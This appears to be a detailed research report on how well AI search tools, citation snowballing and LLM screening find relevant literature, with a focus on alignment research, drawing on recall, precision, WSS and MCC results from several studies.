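The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which commissions reviews of medical evidence, funds a continually updated review of automation tools. Adam, who presented the review in May 2026, reported that it had found 18 studies of 22 search tools. Compared with search strategies written by people, the tools had a median recall of 17% and a median precision of 7%. But recall ranged from 0% to 97% and precision from 0% to 94%, so the medians are a poor guide to any particular tool. The review's latest search was in October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

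Elicit's results also vary considerably. In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder tested it on the questions from four completed reviews. It found between 25.5% and 69.2% of the eligible studies, or 39.5% on average, while the reviews' own searches had found 94.5%. Its average precision was 41.8%, against 7.55% for the original searches. The precision comparison is biased in Elicit's favor because its figure covers only the papers left after screening, while the figure for the original searches covers everything they returned.

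Elicit selected the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant and then screened them. Across the four reviews, about 56% of the eligible studies were among the 500, and screening then removed 34 of those eligible studies. Semantic Scholar, the index Elicit searched, contained 76 of the 91 studies from the original reviews that never reached the 500. Gaps in the index explain only about a sixth of those losses, and the rest came from the query or the ranking.

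*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* describes a similar test on four glaucoma reviews. Elicit found 15 of 30 studies for the first review, 2 of 32 for the second, 6 of 14 for the third and 3 of 30 for the fourth. When the researchers typed a Boolean query for the first review instead of plain keywords, Elicit found none of its 30 studies.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) had physicists list the most important papers for eight planned projects. The researchers gave mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini a description of each project, at most six sentences long. Papers chosen by both the physicists and the chatbots made up only 2.2% to 5.4% of their combined lists. This is a harsher measure than recall, because every extra paper a chatbot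 suggests lowers it. By recall, the chatbots found 6% to 9% of the physicists' 194 papers. The matching was also strict, counting a paper as two if a physicist filed it under "recent" and a chatbot filed it under "other".

The highest recall was on RollingEval-Jun25, a set of 250 computer science papers from June 2025. It belongs to a series that began with *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024). Sahu and colleagues used it to measure what share of each paper's references a system could recover. Keyword queries to arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar never recovered much more than 15%, no matter how many results were counted. A deep research pipeline that also collected the references of the papers it found recovered more than 80%. Reranking can't add papers, so most of that gain must come from following references.

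However, the pipeline needed 10,000 candidates to reach that recall. The papers in this test had about 37 references each, so a reader would find roughly 30 of them among 10,000 results. Recall was 22.2% in the first 100 results and 51.9% in the first 1,000. The rerankers also compared candidates with the text of the finished paper, which a researcher starting a project does not have.

*WisPaper* (2025) reports that, given only the topic of a survey, its own search tool found 22.3% of the papers that experts had included, and OpenAI's o3 found 20.9%.

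| Test | Tools tested | What the tool received | What counted as relevant | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and Golder | Elicit, early 2025 | A review question and eligibility criteria | Eligible studies found by the reviews or Elicit | 39.5% on average |
| Hell and colleagues | Three chatbots, mid-2025 | Up to six sentences about a project | One physicist's list | 6–9% |
| *WisPaper* | WisPaper and o3, 2025 | A survey topic | Papers in the survey | 21–22% |
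| Sahu and colleagues | Deep research pipeline, 2026 | A finished paper | That paper's references | 22% in the first 100; over 80% in 10,000 |
| Ding and colleagues | Six models, 2026 | A problem without its solution | Up to ten earlier works that contributed to the solution | 7–21.5% |
| Pan and colleagues, checked queries | Seven models, 2026 | A description of the papers wanted | Papers judged to match | 64.8% for the best |

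The share of relevant papers found depends most on the task. GPT-5.6-Sol found 64.8% on the checked ScholarQuest queries but only 12.2% on INSPIRE. ScholarQuest queries describe the papers themselves, and everything the model returns counts, while INSPIRE queries describe a problem and the agent can submit only ten papers.

The model matters too, though less. On INSPIRE, where all the models faced the same task, the best had three times the recall of the worst. An older test suggests some progress on medical reviews: GPT-4 recovered 13.7% of the studies in 11 reviews on shoulder injuries, and Google's Bard recovered none (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024). But in July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one of their physics projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. The references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 contained no errors, but it found 4 of the physicist's 14 papers, the same number as ChatGPT-4o a year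 earlier. This one project suggests that a model can become much better at citing papers accurately without choosing the same ones as an expert.

A low score may also be due to the search engine the model uses. Chen (2026) found that giving an agent a better search engine for the same documents sometimes doubled its accuracy.

None of these tests focuses on alignment research. The closest are INSPIRE, ScholarQuest and RollingEval, which cover computer science, but they rely on arXiv papers and so can't measure how well a tool finds forum posts. Someone checking whether anybody has tried an idea is much like INSPIRE's agents, which start with the problem but not the words that earlier researchers used. For that kind of search, recall of about 20% is probably a better guide than 65%.

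### Are human reference lists a fair standard?

Low recall against a human reference list may mean that the list is poor, and Sahu and colleagues argue that human lists often are. They had an LLM rate how relevant each reference was to the paper citing it. The LLM rated 51.4% of the human references at least moderately relevant, compared with 86.0% and 87.8% for equally long lists from the two best rerankers. Human references also shared an author with the citing paper more often (5.1% compared with about 2%). Many of the low-rated references were to general tools, such as the PyTorch software library or the ImageNet image collection.

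The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The rerankers and the LLM judge both used the full text of the citing paper and the title and abstract of the candidate. The rerankers chose papers that looked similar in topic, and the judge rated such papers higher, so the rerankers had an advantage. Sahu and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against human ones. Most of the low-rated human references were still somewhat relevant. About 38% of all human references scored 40 out of 100, which the scale defines as covering the subject as a secondary element, and only about 10% scored lower.

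Self-citation can't explain much of the gap either. It accounts for about three percentage points of a list, and the judge rated references that shared an author slightly higher than the rest, averaging 56 compared with 51 to 53.

Even if the judge is right, faulty reference lists explain only part of the low recall. A perfect search for relevant papers would then recover about half of a typical list. The best reranker recovered 22.2% in its first 100 results, which is at most 43% of the relevant references.

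This excuse applies less to other tests. INSPIRE used LLM judges to remove citations that had not contributed to the solution, such as those to general tools, and the best agent still found only 21.5% of the rest. INSPIRE is unfair in a different way, because it counts only the work behind the published solution, and another good solution could build on different earlier work. The Elicit comparison used a set of studies that met written eligibility criteria as its standard. Elicit missed about 60% of them, which author habits can't explain.

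Low overlap may be normal when far more relevant papers exist than anyone will list. This explanation is strongest for the physics study, where each list came from one person. No second physicist searched for the same project, so it is unclear how much two experts would have agreed. On the project that Hell and colleagues repeated, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 had only seven papers in common, about 9% of their combined lists.

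Human lists are certainly incomplete. For each chatbot, the physicists judged between 118 and 157 references relevant that were missing from their own lists. They called only 20 of ChatGPT Deep Research's 157 references irrelevant. Hell and colleagues observe that the chatbots stayed close to the project's keywords, while the physicists also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. It may therefore be worth combining the two kinds of search.

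Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviews had missed, and Lau and Golder confirmed these with the reviews' authors. The four on fertility treatment were in neither MEDLINE nor Embase, the main medical databases. Such omissions from a review's list make a tool's precision look too low, but they don't explain why the tool misses papers that are on the list. The reviews' own recall of 94.5% is probably too high as well, because it doesn't account for studies that both the reviews and Elicit missed.

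Standards built by LLMs also have gaps. Pan and colleagues collected candidate papers with several search engines and by following citations, then used LLM judges to decide which ones matched each query. Three experts rechecked 150 papers the judges had rated full matches and confirmed 129. But if all of those searches missed a steerability paper, it would not be among the answers, and no tool would lose points for missing it. Researchers reduced this problem by looking for missing papers when they checked the 100 queries, but they searched the same arXiv collection.

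### Results that change from run to run

An AI search can also give different results when repeated. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, tested four widely available AI tools in 16 runs, comparing up to 20 records from each with a set compiled by a librarian. Requests in ordinary language often returned too few records, and these overlapped little with the librarian's. Boolean queries, run in the commercial index Scopus, gave more complete and traceable results, but these still changed between runs. Kudelka concludes that a set of records can be unstable even if each record is correct.

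A fixed Boolean query on an unchanged index should return the same results each time, so some of the instability probably came from the AI tools writing different queries. The index and the search engine can change too. Chen notes that commercial web search services don't disclose their ranking methods, which may change without notice. A researcher who repeats a search a month later can't easily tell whether the model or the search engine caused a difference in the results.

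In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, Tay argues that repeatability is crucial for systematic reviews, while researchers in areas with unsettled terminology may care more about finding papers that keyword search would miss. Alignment is such an area, but anyone who claims that an idea is new also needs a search that others can check. Researchers can get some of both benefits by using an agent to find relevant terms, such as "steerability", then running those terms as a Boolean query and saving the query, the date and the results.

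## Following citations and similarity graphs

Following citations avoids the vocabulary problem, because it doesn't depend on the words a paper uses. A paper on steerability may never mention alignment, but it probably cites some papers that do. A researcher who has one of those can look up the later papers that cite it and find the steerability paper among them. But this only finds works connected by citations, directly or through other papers, to the ones the researcher started with.

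### Four ways to measure how related two papers are

The simplest link between two papers is a direct citation, where one cites the other. Snowballing follows these links backward to a paper's references and forward to later papers that cite it. Co-citation links two papers if a third paper cites both. Bibliographic coupling links two papers if they cite the same earlier work. Embedding-based similarity usually compares titles and abstracts, as embedding search does, so it usually needs no citation data.

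*StatCite* (2026), a dataset of citations in statistics and data science, defines co-citation and coupling with a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if paper i cites paper j and 0 if it doesn't:

co-citations of i and j = (AᵀA)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aₖᵢ Aₖⱼ

shared references of i and j = (AAᵀ)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Aⱼₖ

The co-citation sum counts the papers k that cite both i and j. The other sum counts the works k that both i and j cite.

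Raw counts favour papers with long reference lists, so it is common to divide by the lengths of the lists. Suppose a steerability paper has 30 references, a paper on training with human ratings has 40, and they share 12. If each paper is a vector with a 1 for every work it cites, the dot product is 12 and the vectors' lengths are √30 and √40. The cosine is then

12 / √(30 × 40) = 12 / 34.6 ≈ 0.35.

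Dividing by the shorter list instead would give 12 / 30 = 0.40, so scores from tools with different formulas aren't comparable.

If the second work is instead a forum post that links to the same 12 works, and no index has parsed those links into a reference list, the post has no recorded references to share with any paper. Its coupling score is therefore zero, however relevant it is.

Bibliographic coupling works as soon as a paper appears, because its references are already fixed, whereas co-citation works only after later papers cite the paper alongside another work.

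| Measure | What links two works | New paper that nobody has cited | Forum post without a parsed reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | One cites the other | Reachable through its own references | Reachable only if the index records papers citing it |
| Co-citation | Later papers cite both | Unreachable | Reachable only if the index records papers citing it |
| Bibliographic coupling | Both cite the same works | Reachable | Unreachable |
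| Text embedding | Similar wording or meaning | Reachable | Reachable if the tool has its text |

An embedding can represent citations as well as text. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) turned each paper's reference list into a compact vector and grouped papers with similar vectors. Like plain bibliographic coupling, this method would be unable to place a post without references. The 2022 clustering of alignment research could include posts because it compared text.

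### How three popular tools choose papers

Connected Papers draws a graph around one starting paper. By its own account, it analyses about 50,000 papers for each graph and keeps the few dozen with the strongest connections. Its similarity score is based on co-citation and bibliographic coupling, so two papers can appear close together without citing each other. SMU Libraries, which recommends the tool to students, notes that coupling lets it handle very new papers with few citations. But the data come from Semantic Scholar, so the graph is unlikely to include forum posts.

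ResearchRabbit accepts several starting papers and collects candidates connected to them, most often by a direct citation, but sometimes by a shared reference, a shared author or a similar title or abstract. It then ranks the candidates, which can number in the hundreds of thousands, by a mixture of the same connections. Users can limit the candidates, for example to papers that cite the starting ones, but can't adjust the ranking. According to ResearchRabbit, the tool recommends the most influential articles in the local citation network, judged by the number and quality of their citations. This is useful for learning a field's main papers, but less suitable for checking whether anybody has tried an idea, because an earlier attempt may have few citations.

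Litmaps offers three algorithms. One looks for the papers with the most connections among the starting papers' citations and references, another looks for other work by the same groups of co-authors, and the third compares titles and abstracts. For a single starting paper, the citation algorithm also uses what Litmaps calls co-citations, which it defines as "all the citations of the references". Papers that cite the same references are usually called bibliographically coupled, so a reader who takes "co-citations" literally would misjudge how the tool treats new papers.

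HKUST Library's *Citation Mapping Tools for Literature Discovery* warns that a paper with too few citations may return no results in Litmaps. Litmaps suggests its text algorithm for finding papers that have fewer citations or come from unfamiliar places, so that algorithm is the better choice for obscure alignment work. Litmaps suggests its citation algorithm for finding "all relevant articles", but gives no recall figure to support this. Connected Papers and ResearchRabbit don't give recall figures in their explanations either.

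### A database built by Claude from 350 papers

The newcomer mentioned earlier, a former quantitative trader, built a database of AI safety papers in 2026 because there was no easy way to find, say, every paper on a particular technique. The newcomer first asked Claude for as many safety papers as it could find, along with any existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The newcomer then collected the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these. Claude confidently classified about 3,000 of them as AI safety, read those, and recorded a summary, tags and other details for each. The database has since grown to nearly 4,000 papers.

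Claude kept about 38% of the papers the citation rule collected, so the rule was an efficient filter. But the rule also excluded several kinds of relevant papers before Claude could screen them.

The rule most obviously misses papers from communities with few ties to the starting papers. It excludes a paper that cites only two of them, even if that paper is entirely about alignment. As a rough illustration, suppose papers in one community cite an average of five starting papers and papers in another cite an average of two, with both counts following a Poisson distribution. The rule would collect 88% of the papers from the first community and 32% from the second, although both groups are equally relevant.

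The rule also collects only papers that cite the starting papers, not the works that the starting papers cite. Even if all 350 starting papers cited the same older paper, it would be missing unless it was a starting paper itself or cited three of them. This puts early papers at a disadvantage, since a paper from 2020 can't cite a starting paper from 2024. The author suspects that the database is missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular.

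The author acknowledges that the database is biased toward its starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and other work without an arXiv version. Claude helped choose the starting papers, so the gaps in an ordinary AI search affected the rest of the collection.

Readers soon found that papers were missing, including the Distill and Transformer Circuits papers mentioned earlier. The reader who pointed these out used to work on the team behind Transformer Circuits, and said the arXiv versions of its papers have almost no citations. Presumably people cite the web pages instead. A tool that counts citations to the arXiv records would then treat some of the field's better-known papers as obscure.

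Another reader asked about LessWrong posts. Claude's original search had found only a couple. The author hadn't found a systematic way to collect more, but has since begun adding them using the Alignment Research Dataset. These comments don't show what share of the literature is missing, because readers can only point out works they already know.

The three-citation threshold could be lower, but that would mean reading more papers. Janssens, Gwinn and colleagues (2020), in *Novel citation-based search method for scientific literature*, measured a similar trade-off for co-citation. They tried to recover the studies included in 250 published reviews, starting from the two most-cited studies in each. Checking everything that a later paper had cited alongside a starting study found 75% of the included studies, but it meant reading a median of 5,151 titles. Requiring at least two co-citations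 reduced the reading to about 1,100 titles and recall to 60%. The 100 or so top-ranked titles contained 37.5% of the included studies.

### New, rarely cited and isolated work

A researcher can find a new paper through the older work it cites, but one who starts from the new paper has few later papers to follow, because citations take time to accumulate. In the tests by Janssens and colleagues, median recall was 37.5% when fewer than 20 papers cited the starting studies and 80% when between 100 and 200 did. The 37.5% figure is imprecise because only seven of the 250 reviews were in that group, but fewer than 20 citations would be normal for a recent alignment paper.

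Some work is hard to find by following citations even after many years, because researchers on the same topic don't always cite each other. Janssens and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 259 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others). The included articles formed a single citation network in only 46% of the meta-analyses, two separate networks in 39%, and three or more in 15%. Someone who followed citations among the articles in one network would never reach the others.

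Alignment may have this kind of divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that 83.1% of co-authorship links are between researchers on the same side. This is only indirect evidence about citations, because people can cite researchers they never write with, but a search that starts only from safety papers could plausibly miss relevant ethics papers.

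*Automated citation searching in systematic review production* found little correlation between the number of starting papers and recall. The type of starting paper may matter more. Papers that set out a framework or a consensus definition had the highest median recall, probably because many later authors cite them, though the differences between types weren't statistically significant. The nearest equivalents in alignment are probably research agendas and papers that introduced a widely used term.

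The order of the steps can matter as much as the starting papers. In *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies*, Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) repeated a software engineering review about collaboration between industry and universities. A single Scopus search for 2010 to 2014 gave them nine relevant starting papers. They then followed references and citations from every relevant paper until they found no more, reaching 43.

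They also worked out what they would have found with less effort:

| How they followed citations from the nine papers | Relevant papers found |
|---|---|
| Both directions, from every relevant paper | 43 |
| Backward and forward in alternate rounds | 40 |
| All backward steps, then all forward steps | 38 |
| All forward steps, then all backward steps | 23 |
| Backward and forward separately | 23 |

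The starting papers were recent, so few later papers cited them. Their references led to older papers, and searching forward for papers that cited those found many more. Searching forward first lost this benefit, and the Claude-built database was made using only a forward step. A researcher who starts from recent alignment papers should probably follow their references first, then look for papers that cite those references.

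### How much snowballing finds

The highest recall figures come from tests that started with some of the right answers.

| Test | Starting papers | What the researchers followed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated citation searching*, 27 reviews | Background papers | One step in each direction | 36% (median) |
| Janssens and colleagues, 250 reviews | Two most-cited included studies | Co-citations, then direct citations | 75% (median) |
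| Mourão, Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews*, three software engineering reviews | Relevant papers from a Google Scholar search | Repeated steps in both directions | 30%, 71% and 79% |

*Automated citation searching* tried to imitate a team with no prior knowledge of the relevant studies. It started from papers cited in each review's background or methods section, leaving out any that were among the review's included studies. The 36% recall is for the best combination of starting papers for each review, which a real team could not have picked in advance. Recall exceeded 80% for only three of the 27 reviews. True recall might be somewhat higher, because the calculation assumed that the original reviews had found every relevant study, and it also missed some papers that lacked standard identifiers.

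Janssens and colleagues started from a much easier position. An alignment researcher who knows two central papers on a topic is in a similar position and might hope for similar recall if the literature is old enough. A researcher who is only checking whether an idea is new is closer to the 36% case.

Mourão and colleagues found that snowballing did not consistently beat database searches in the three software engineering reviews. In one review, snowballing recovered 71% of the relevant papers and the database searches 43%. In another, snowballing recovered only 30% and the database searches 80%. The database searches recovered 79% in the third. Using both makes more sense, since one round of snowballing from the database results raised recall to 90% in one review and 100% in the other two.

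Those last figures are inflated because the reference standard came from reviews that had themselves combined database searches with repeated snowballing. The extra round added 31 relevant papers across the three reviews but required checking 1,654 more records, or about 53 for each relevant paper. An LLM can now do much of that checking, provided it screens accurately.

A test on 66 medical reviews supports this. PubMed searches found an average of 75% of the studies included in each review. The developers of an open-source tool then followed citations two steps out from those studies and ranked the results by how many citation paths led to each. Adding the top 500 results raised average recall to 91%. This was clearly a better tradeoff than adding the whole output, up to 10,000 papers, which raised recall to 97% but would have left a reader with a median of about 8,400 papers to check instead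 of 1,900.

How much snowballing adds to a single review is hard to predict. *From Little Things Big Things Grow* (2022) mentions a review that found 51% of its included studies through snowballing. In the case study *Citation searching*, snowballing added only one study to a review that included 40. The gain depends on how much the original search missed, which reviewers don't know beforehand. The replication by Wohlin and colleagues found 43 papers using one database search followed by snowballing. The original review had found 33 using 54 search strings and some snowballing, and only 20 papers were in both. Part of that difference came from the replication's broader reading of the inclusion criteria rather than from the search.

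Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2024), in *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications*, compared these measures. They took 3,000 biomedical reviews from 2022, used some of each review's references as starting papers, and tried to recover the rest. Co-citation did better than coupling or direct citation, and combining all three did better still. Their results suggest that adding text similarity helps further. The references dated from 2010 to 2021, so most had had years to collect citations. Most of the safety papers in the three-conference count are newer, so co-citation's advantage would probably be smaller for them, and coupling and text similarity relatively more useful.

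There seems to be no published test of how much alignment literature researchers can find with snowballing, Connected Papers, ResearchRabbit or Litmaps. The nearest evidence is the computer science test by Sahu and colleagues, where following references probably accounted for most of the deep research pipeline's recall. The results above should carry over reasonably well to older alignment papers with ordinary reference lists, but they are a poor guide to very recent preprints and a worse one to forum posts.

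For posts, the closest comparison is *Investigating the use of Snowballing on Gray Literature Reviews* (2024), which tested snowballing through online discussions instead of papers. Following explicit links between discussions turned up 84 results, 34 of them relevant (40%). Following "related" links, which connect discussions with similar content, turned up 260, 128 of them relevant (49%). The related links therefore led to almost four times as many relevant discussions without lowering precision. The kind of forum and the subject were different, but the result suggests that someone who has found one good LessWrong post should look for posts with similar text as well as following its links.

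## Screening search results for relevance

Searching and snowballing both return many more records than belong in a review. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) cites an estimate that an experienced reviewer needs 30 seconds per abstract. At that speed, screening 10,000 records takes 83 hours, and careful reviews have two people screen independently.

Software can shorten screening by ranking records so that relevant ones come first (active learning) or by applying written criteria to each record (LLM screening).

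### How the two methods work

In active learning, a person labels a few records as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns which words or embedding features separate the two groups and ranks the unread records by predicted relevance. The person reads and labels the top ones, and the model reorders the rest after each new label. If this works, most relevant records appear early and the person can stop before reading them all, though deciding when to stop is a separate problem.

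The model needs no written definition of relevance, which is convenient because researchers disagree about how to define the field. But it learns from all of the person's screening decisions, including mistakes, and ranks records higher when they resemble those already accepted. If the first twenty accepted papers are all about training on human ratings, a paper on steerability may stay near the bottom. Godhwani and Benrimoh describe two older tools of this kind, Abstrackr and Rayyan. Abstrackr's recall could fall when it had few labels. Rayyan was more consistent, but people still had to read most of the records.

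In LLM screening, the model receives the review's criteria with one title and abstract, and returns a decision. It needs no labelled records to start. It judges each record separately, so one odd decision doesn't affect the next, but if it misreads a criterion, it will probably do so across all the records.

### Work saved over sampling

A tool can save any amount of work by rejecting everything. Work saved over sampling (WSS) corrects for this:

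WSS = (TN + FN) / all records − (1 − recall)

The first term is the share of records that nobody has to read. The second is the share a person could skip without any tool, by reading a random sample. Someone who reads a random 95% of the records will find about 95% of the relevant ones while skipping 5% of the reading. A tool that rejected every record would have a WSS of zero. For the tool in the 10,000-record table, WSS is (8,820 + 10) / 10,000 − 0.05 = 0.833, or 83%.

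The formula can be rearranged as

WSS = (1 − prevalence) × (recall + specificity − 1),

so a point of recall counts the same as a point of specificity. A tool with 85% recall and perfect specificity would also score 83%, despite losing 30 relevant papers instead of 10. Evaluators therefore often fix recall, usually at 95%, and compare the work saved at that level. Some report only the first term. Zabaleta and Lin call it workload reduction, and it would give the tool that rejects everything 100%.

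### Prompts and thresholds

SciLitBench, which Zabaleta and Lin released in September 2026, has the most detailed evidence on how to set up an LLM screen. Their review looked for papers that use AI to automate part of a literature review, and they tested three screening prompts on 22 open-weight models. The first prompt asked only whether a paper used AI in this way. The second also listed which steps of a literature review count, and the third added what to exclude, such as ordinary reviews about AI in medicine. Average F2 rose by 17.0% with the second prompt and 28.8% with the third.

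Individual models differed widely from the average. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.25 to 0.79 with the full criteria, while Qwen3 30B fell from 0.71 to 0.57. Detailed criteria are a sensible default, but they are worth testing on the model that will do the screening.

Zabaleta and Lin then combined models by voting. A group of five strong configurations, which kept a record if at least three voted for it, reached an F2 of 0.808, slightly above the best single model's 0.786. For their own review they wanted to miss nothing, so they kept a record if either three of the five strong configurations or four of ten high-recall ones voted for it. Changing the required number of votes moves the balance between recall and workload:

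| Recall on the evaluation set | Precision | Share of records nobody has to read |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.5% | about 90% |
| At least 98% | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| At least 95% | 45.0% | 94.3% |

On the 40,981 records without hand labels, going from the first row to the last would save a person reading about 1,800 abstracts, or 15 hours at 30 seconds each. It could also miss up to 5% of the relevant papers, or nearly 90. Most reviewers would presumably rather read the extra abstracts than risk missing those papers.

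The 100% recall figure comes from part of a hand-labelled sample that contained only 52 relevant records. A later check found two relevant records among 500 that the screen had rejected. If that rate holds for everything it rejected, the screen missed about 147 relevant papers and its recall was closer to 92%. Two records are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that recall on the full set was below 100%.

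A prompt can also tell the model to include a paper when in doubt. Godhwani and Benrimoh tested this on a review of early symptoms of psychosis, which drew its 71 papers from 7,741 abstracts. With the original criteria, grok-4-fast found 31 of the 71 and wrongly kept 159 others. With reorganised criteria that favoured inclusion, it found 60 and wrongly kept 1,896. WSS rose from 41% to 59%, so the extra reading was worthwhile by that measure, but the model still missed 11 papers.

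### Why adding models helps less than expected

If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

Models share many errors. Godhwani and Benrimoh paired grok-4-fast with gpt-5-nano on the psychosis review and kept any paper that either model accepted. The pair found 31 of the 71 relevant papers, no more than grok-4-fast found alone, and wrongly kept 396 others. Requiring both models to accept a paper reduced the wrong inclusions to 80, but it also reduced the number of relevant papers found to 22.

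The model gpt-5-mini found 57 papers alone, but only 39 when paired with grok-4-fast under the same either-model rule. Adding a model under this rule can't remove papers, so either gpt-5-mini made different decisions in the paired run or the published figures contain an error. The paper's text and tables also disagree in places, so small differences between its results mean little.

### Fine-tuning on one review

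A team can train a model on its own screening decisions instead of describing the criteria to it. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) did this for a review of generative AI in computer science teaching, in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*. Their model had 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for an ordinary computer. Before this training, it kept 94% of the irrelevant records, which made it useless as a filter. They trained it on 315 labelled abstracts, 121 of them relevant, and ran it on 8,277 others. It kept 31 of the 34 relevant records and about 1,120 irrelevant ones, for a recall of 91%, a precision of 2.7% and a WSS of 77%.

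Training data for fine-tuning is hard to get. The labelled set used for training and initial testing contained 138 of the 172 relevant papers in the collection. Only 2% of all the records were relevant, so a team reading in random order would have to screen about 6,000 records, most of the collection, to find 121 relevant ones. Active learning could find the examples sooner, but fine-tuning still seems better suited to reviews that a team keeps updating, or to checking a human screener's decisions (the use Yamoah and colleagues favour), than to new reviews.

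### Where SciLitBench finds a boundary

After screening abstracts, Zabaleta and Lin tested the same 22 models on full papers. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, kept every relevant paper in the evaluation set with a precision of 91%. This is only a small improvement on keeping all 200 papers labelled for this stage, which would have given 86% because 172 of them were relevant. Examples helped more when they included a quotation from the paper and a sentence explaining the decision, which raised average F2 from 0.55 to 0.63. Some models did not give a usable yes or no.

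Performance fell much further when the models had to extract facts. The best scores for overlap with the human labels were 0.70 for a paper's field, 0.61 for the review stage it automated and 0.37 for its technical approach. The best models recovered 30% of evaluation results and 25% of limitations, and some models were precise in these categories only because they extracted very little. About 92% of the evaluation results that Llama 3 70B extracted were correct, but it recovered only 1% of those in the papers.

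Zabaleta and Lin also ran one model through all the stages on 1,000 papers. Abstract screening kept 97.6% of the relevant ones. The model extracted every tested field correctly for only four of the 33 papers that reached extraction.

Zabaleta and Lin conclude that careful design can make screening dependable, but that complete extraction still needs a person. This makes sense because screening requires one decision, which a reviewer can bias toward caution, while extraction requires finding everything that matters in a long text. But the evidence comes from one review and from open-weight models, many of them old. Zabaleta and Lin tested commercial models only on fields with fixed answers, so newer or commercial models may need less human help to extract results and limitations.

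### Has LLM screening stalled?

Among fields with large screening tests, software engineering is the closest to alignment. In *SESR-Eval*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025) examined the published data of 169 reviews and found 24 with usable screening decisions. These 24 reviews provided 34,528 records, 12% of them relevant, along with the criteria each review used. None of the nine models they tested combined high recall with reasonable precision.

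In October 2026, they repeated the test with newer models. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight new models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with seven old ones on a sample of 1,726 records. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts and runs from −1 through 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect):

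MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

| | Precision | Recall | MCC, all records together | MCC, average over reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven older models | 58% | 51% | 0.433 | 0.347 |
| Eight newer models | 64% | 41% | 0.412 | 0.365 |

Huotala and colleagues conclude that progress has "largely stalled". The MCC figures support that, but the precision and recall figures suggest that the newer models are mainly stricter about which papers they include. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 75% and a recall of 38%, compared with 51% and 64% for the much older GPT-4o. MCC doesn't show which kind of error a tool makes. For example, the tool in the 10,000-record table has an MCC of 0.37, about the same as the newer models' average across reviews, but it keeps 95% of the relevant papers.

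A prompt that favours inclusion, or a lower threshold, might therefore recover much of the lost recall. Huotala and colleagues plan to study thresholds. They mention a test by Thode and colleagues on two software engineering reviews, in which keeping any paper that either of two LLMs accepted gave 99% recall at 27% precision. Huotala and colleagues also ran six of the eight new models at low reasoning effort and gave none of them examples, and stronger models have come out since. Their study is good evidence that a newer model with a plain prompt won't fix screening, but weaker evidence about what the best current setup could do.

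On the full dataset, recall varied more between reviews (15% to 82%) than between models (42% to 66%). A good result on one review is therefore weak evidence of how well screening will work on another.

Huotala and colleagues also measured how often the models agreed, using Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa that stays high when one answer dominates. For the fine-tuned model above, kappa with the human labels was 0.05 and AC1 was 0.84. Average AC1 between models was 0.86 on the full dataset. Much of this agreement must come from papers that are easy to reject, but high agreement combined with poor recall suggests that the models miss many of the same papers, which limits how much voting among them can help.

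Asking the model for a separate decision on each criterion, then keeping only papers that passed them all, lowered recall from 41% to 38%. A drop would be expected, because if a model judges each of five criteria correctly 95% of the time, independently, a relevant paper has only a 77% chance of passing all five.

Rewriting the criteria helped a little. For seven reviews with poor results, Huotala and colleagues spelled out abbreviations, split compound criteria, removed negations and dropped criteria that can't be judged from an abstract, such as publication venue. The models then missed 83% of the relevant papers, down from 88%. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), an analysis of LLM errors in software engineering reviews, also warns against using a review's original criteria unchanged.

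### Can a model's confidence be trusted?

If a model's confidence were reliable, a person could check only the low-confidence decisions. Godhwani and Benrimoh tested this by having each model rate its confidence from 0 to 1 with every decision. They used the psychosis review and a smaller review of how studies that track mental health through digital devices handle social conditions. The smaller review had 821 abstracts to screen and included 63 papers in its final version.

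The researchers measured calibration, the match between confidence and results, in two ways. Expected calibration error groups decisions by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual outcomes. A score of 0 is perfect, and single models scored between 0.38 and 0.79 against the finished reviews. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Pairing grok-4-fast with gpt-5-nano lowered it to between 0.03 and 0.05 on the psychosis review.

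That improvement is less useful than it looks, because the same pair missed more than half of the relevant papers. Fewer than 1% of the abstracts were relevant, so good average calibration can come almost entirely from easy rejections. A tool that rejected every abstract with complete confidence would get a Brier score of 0.009, better than any of the pairs.

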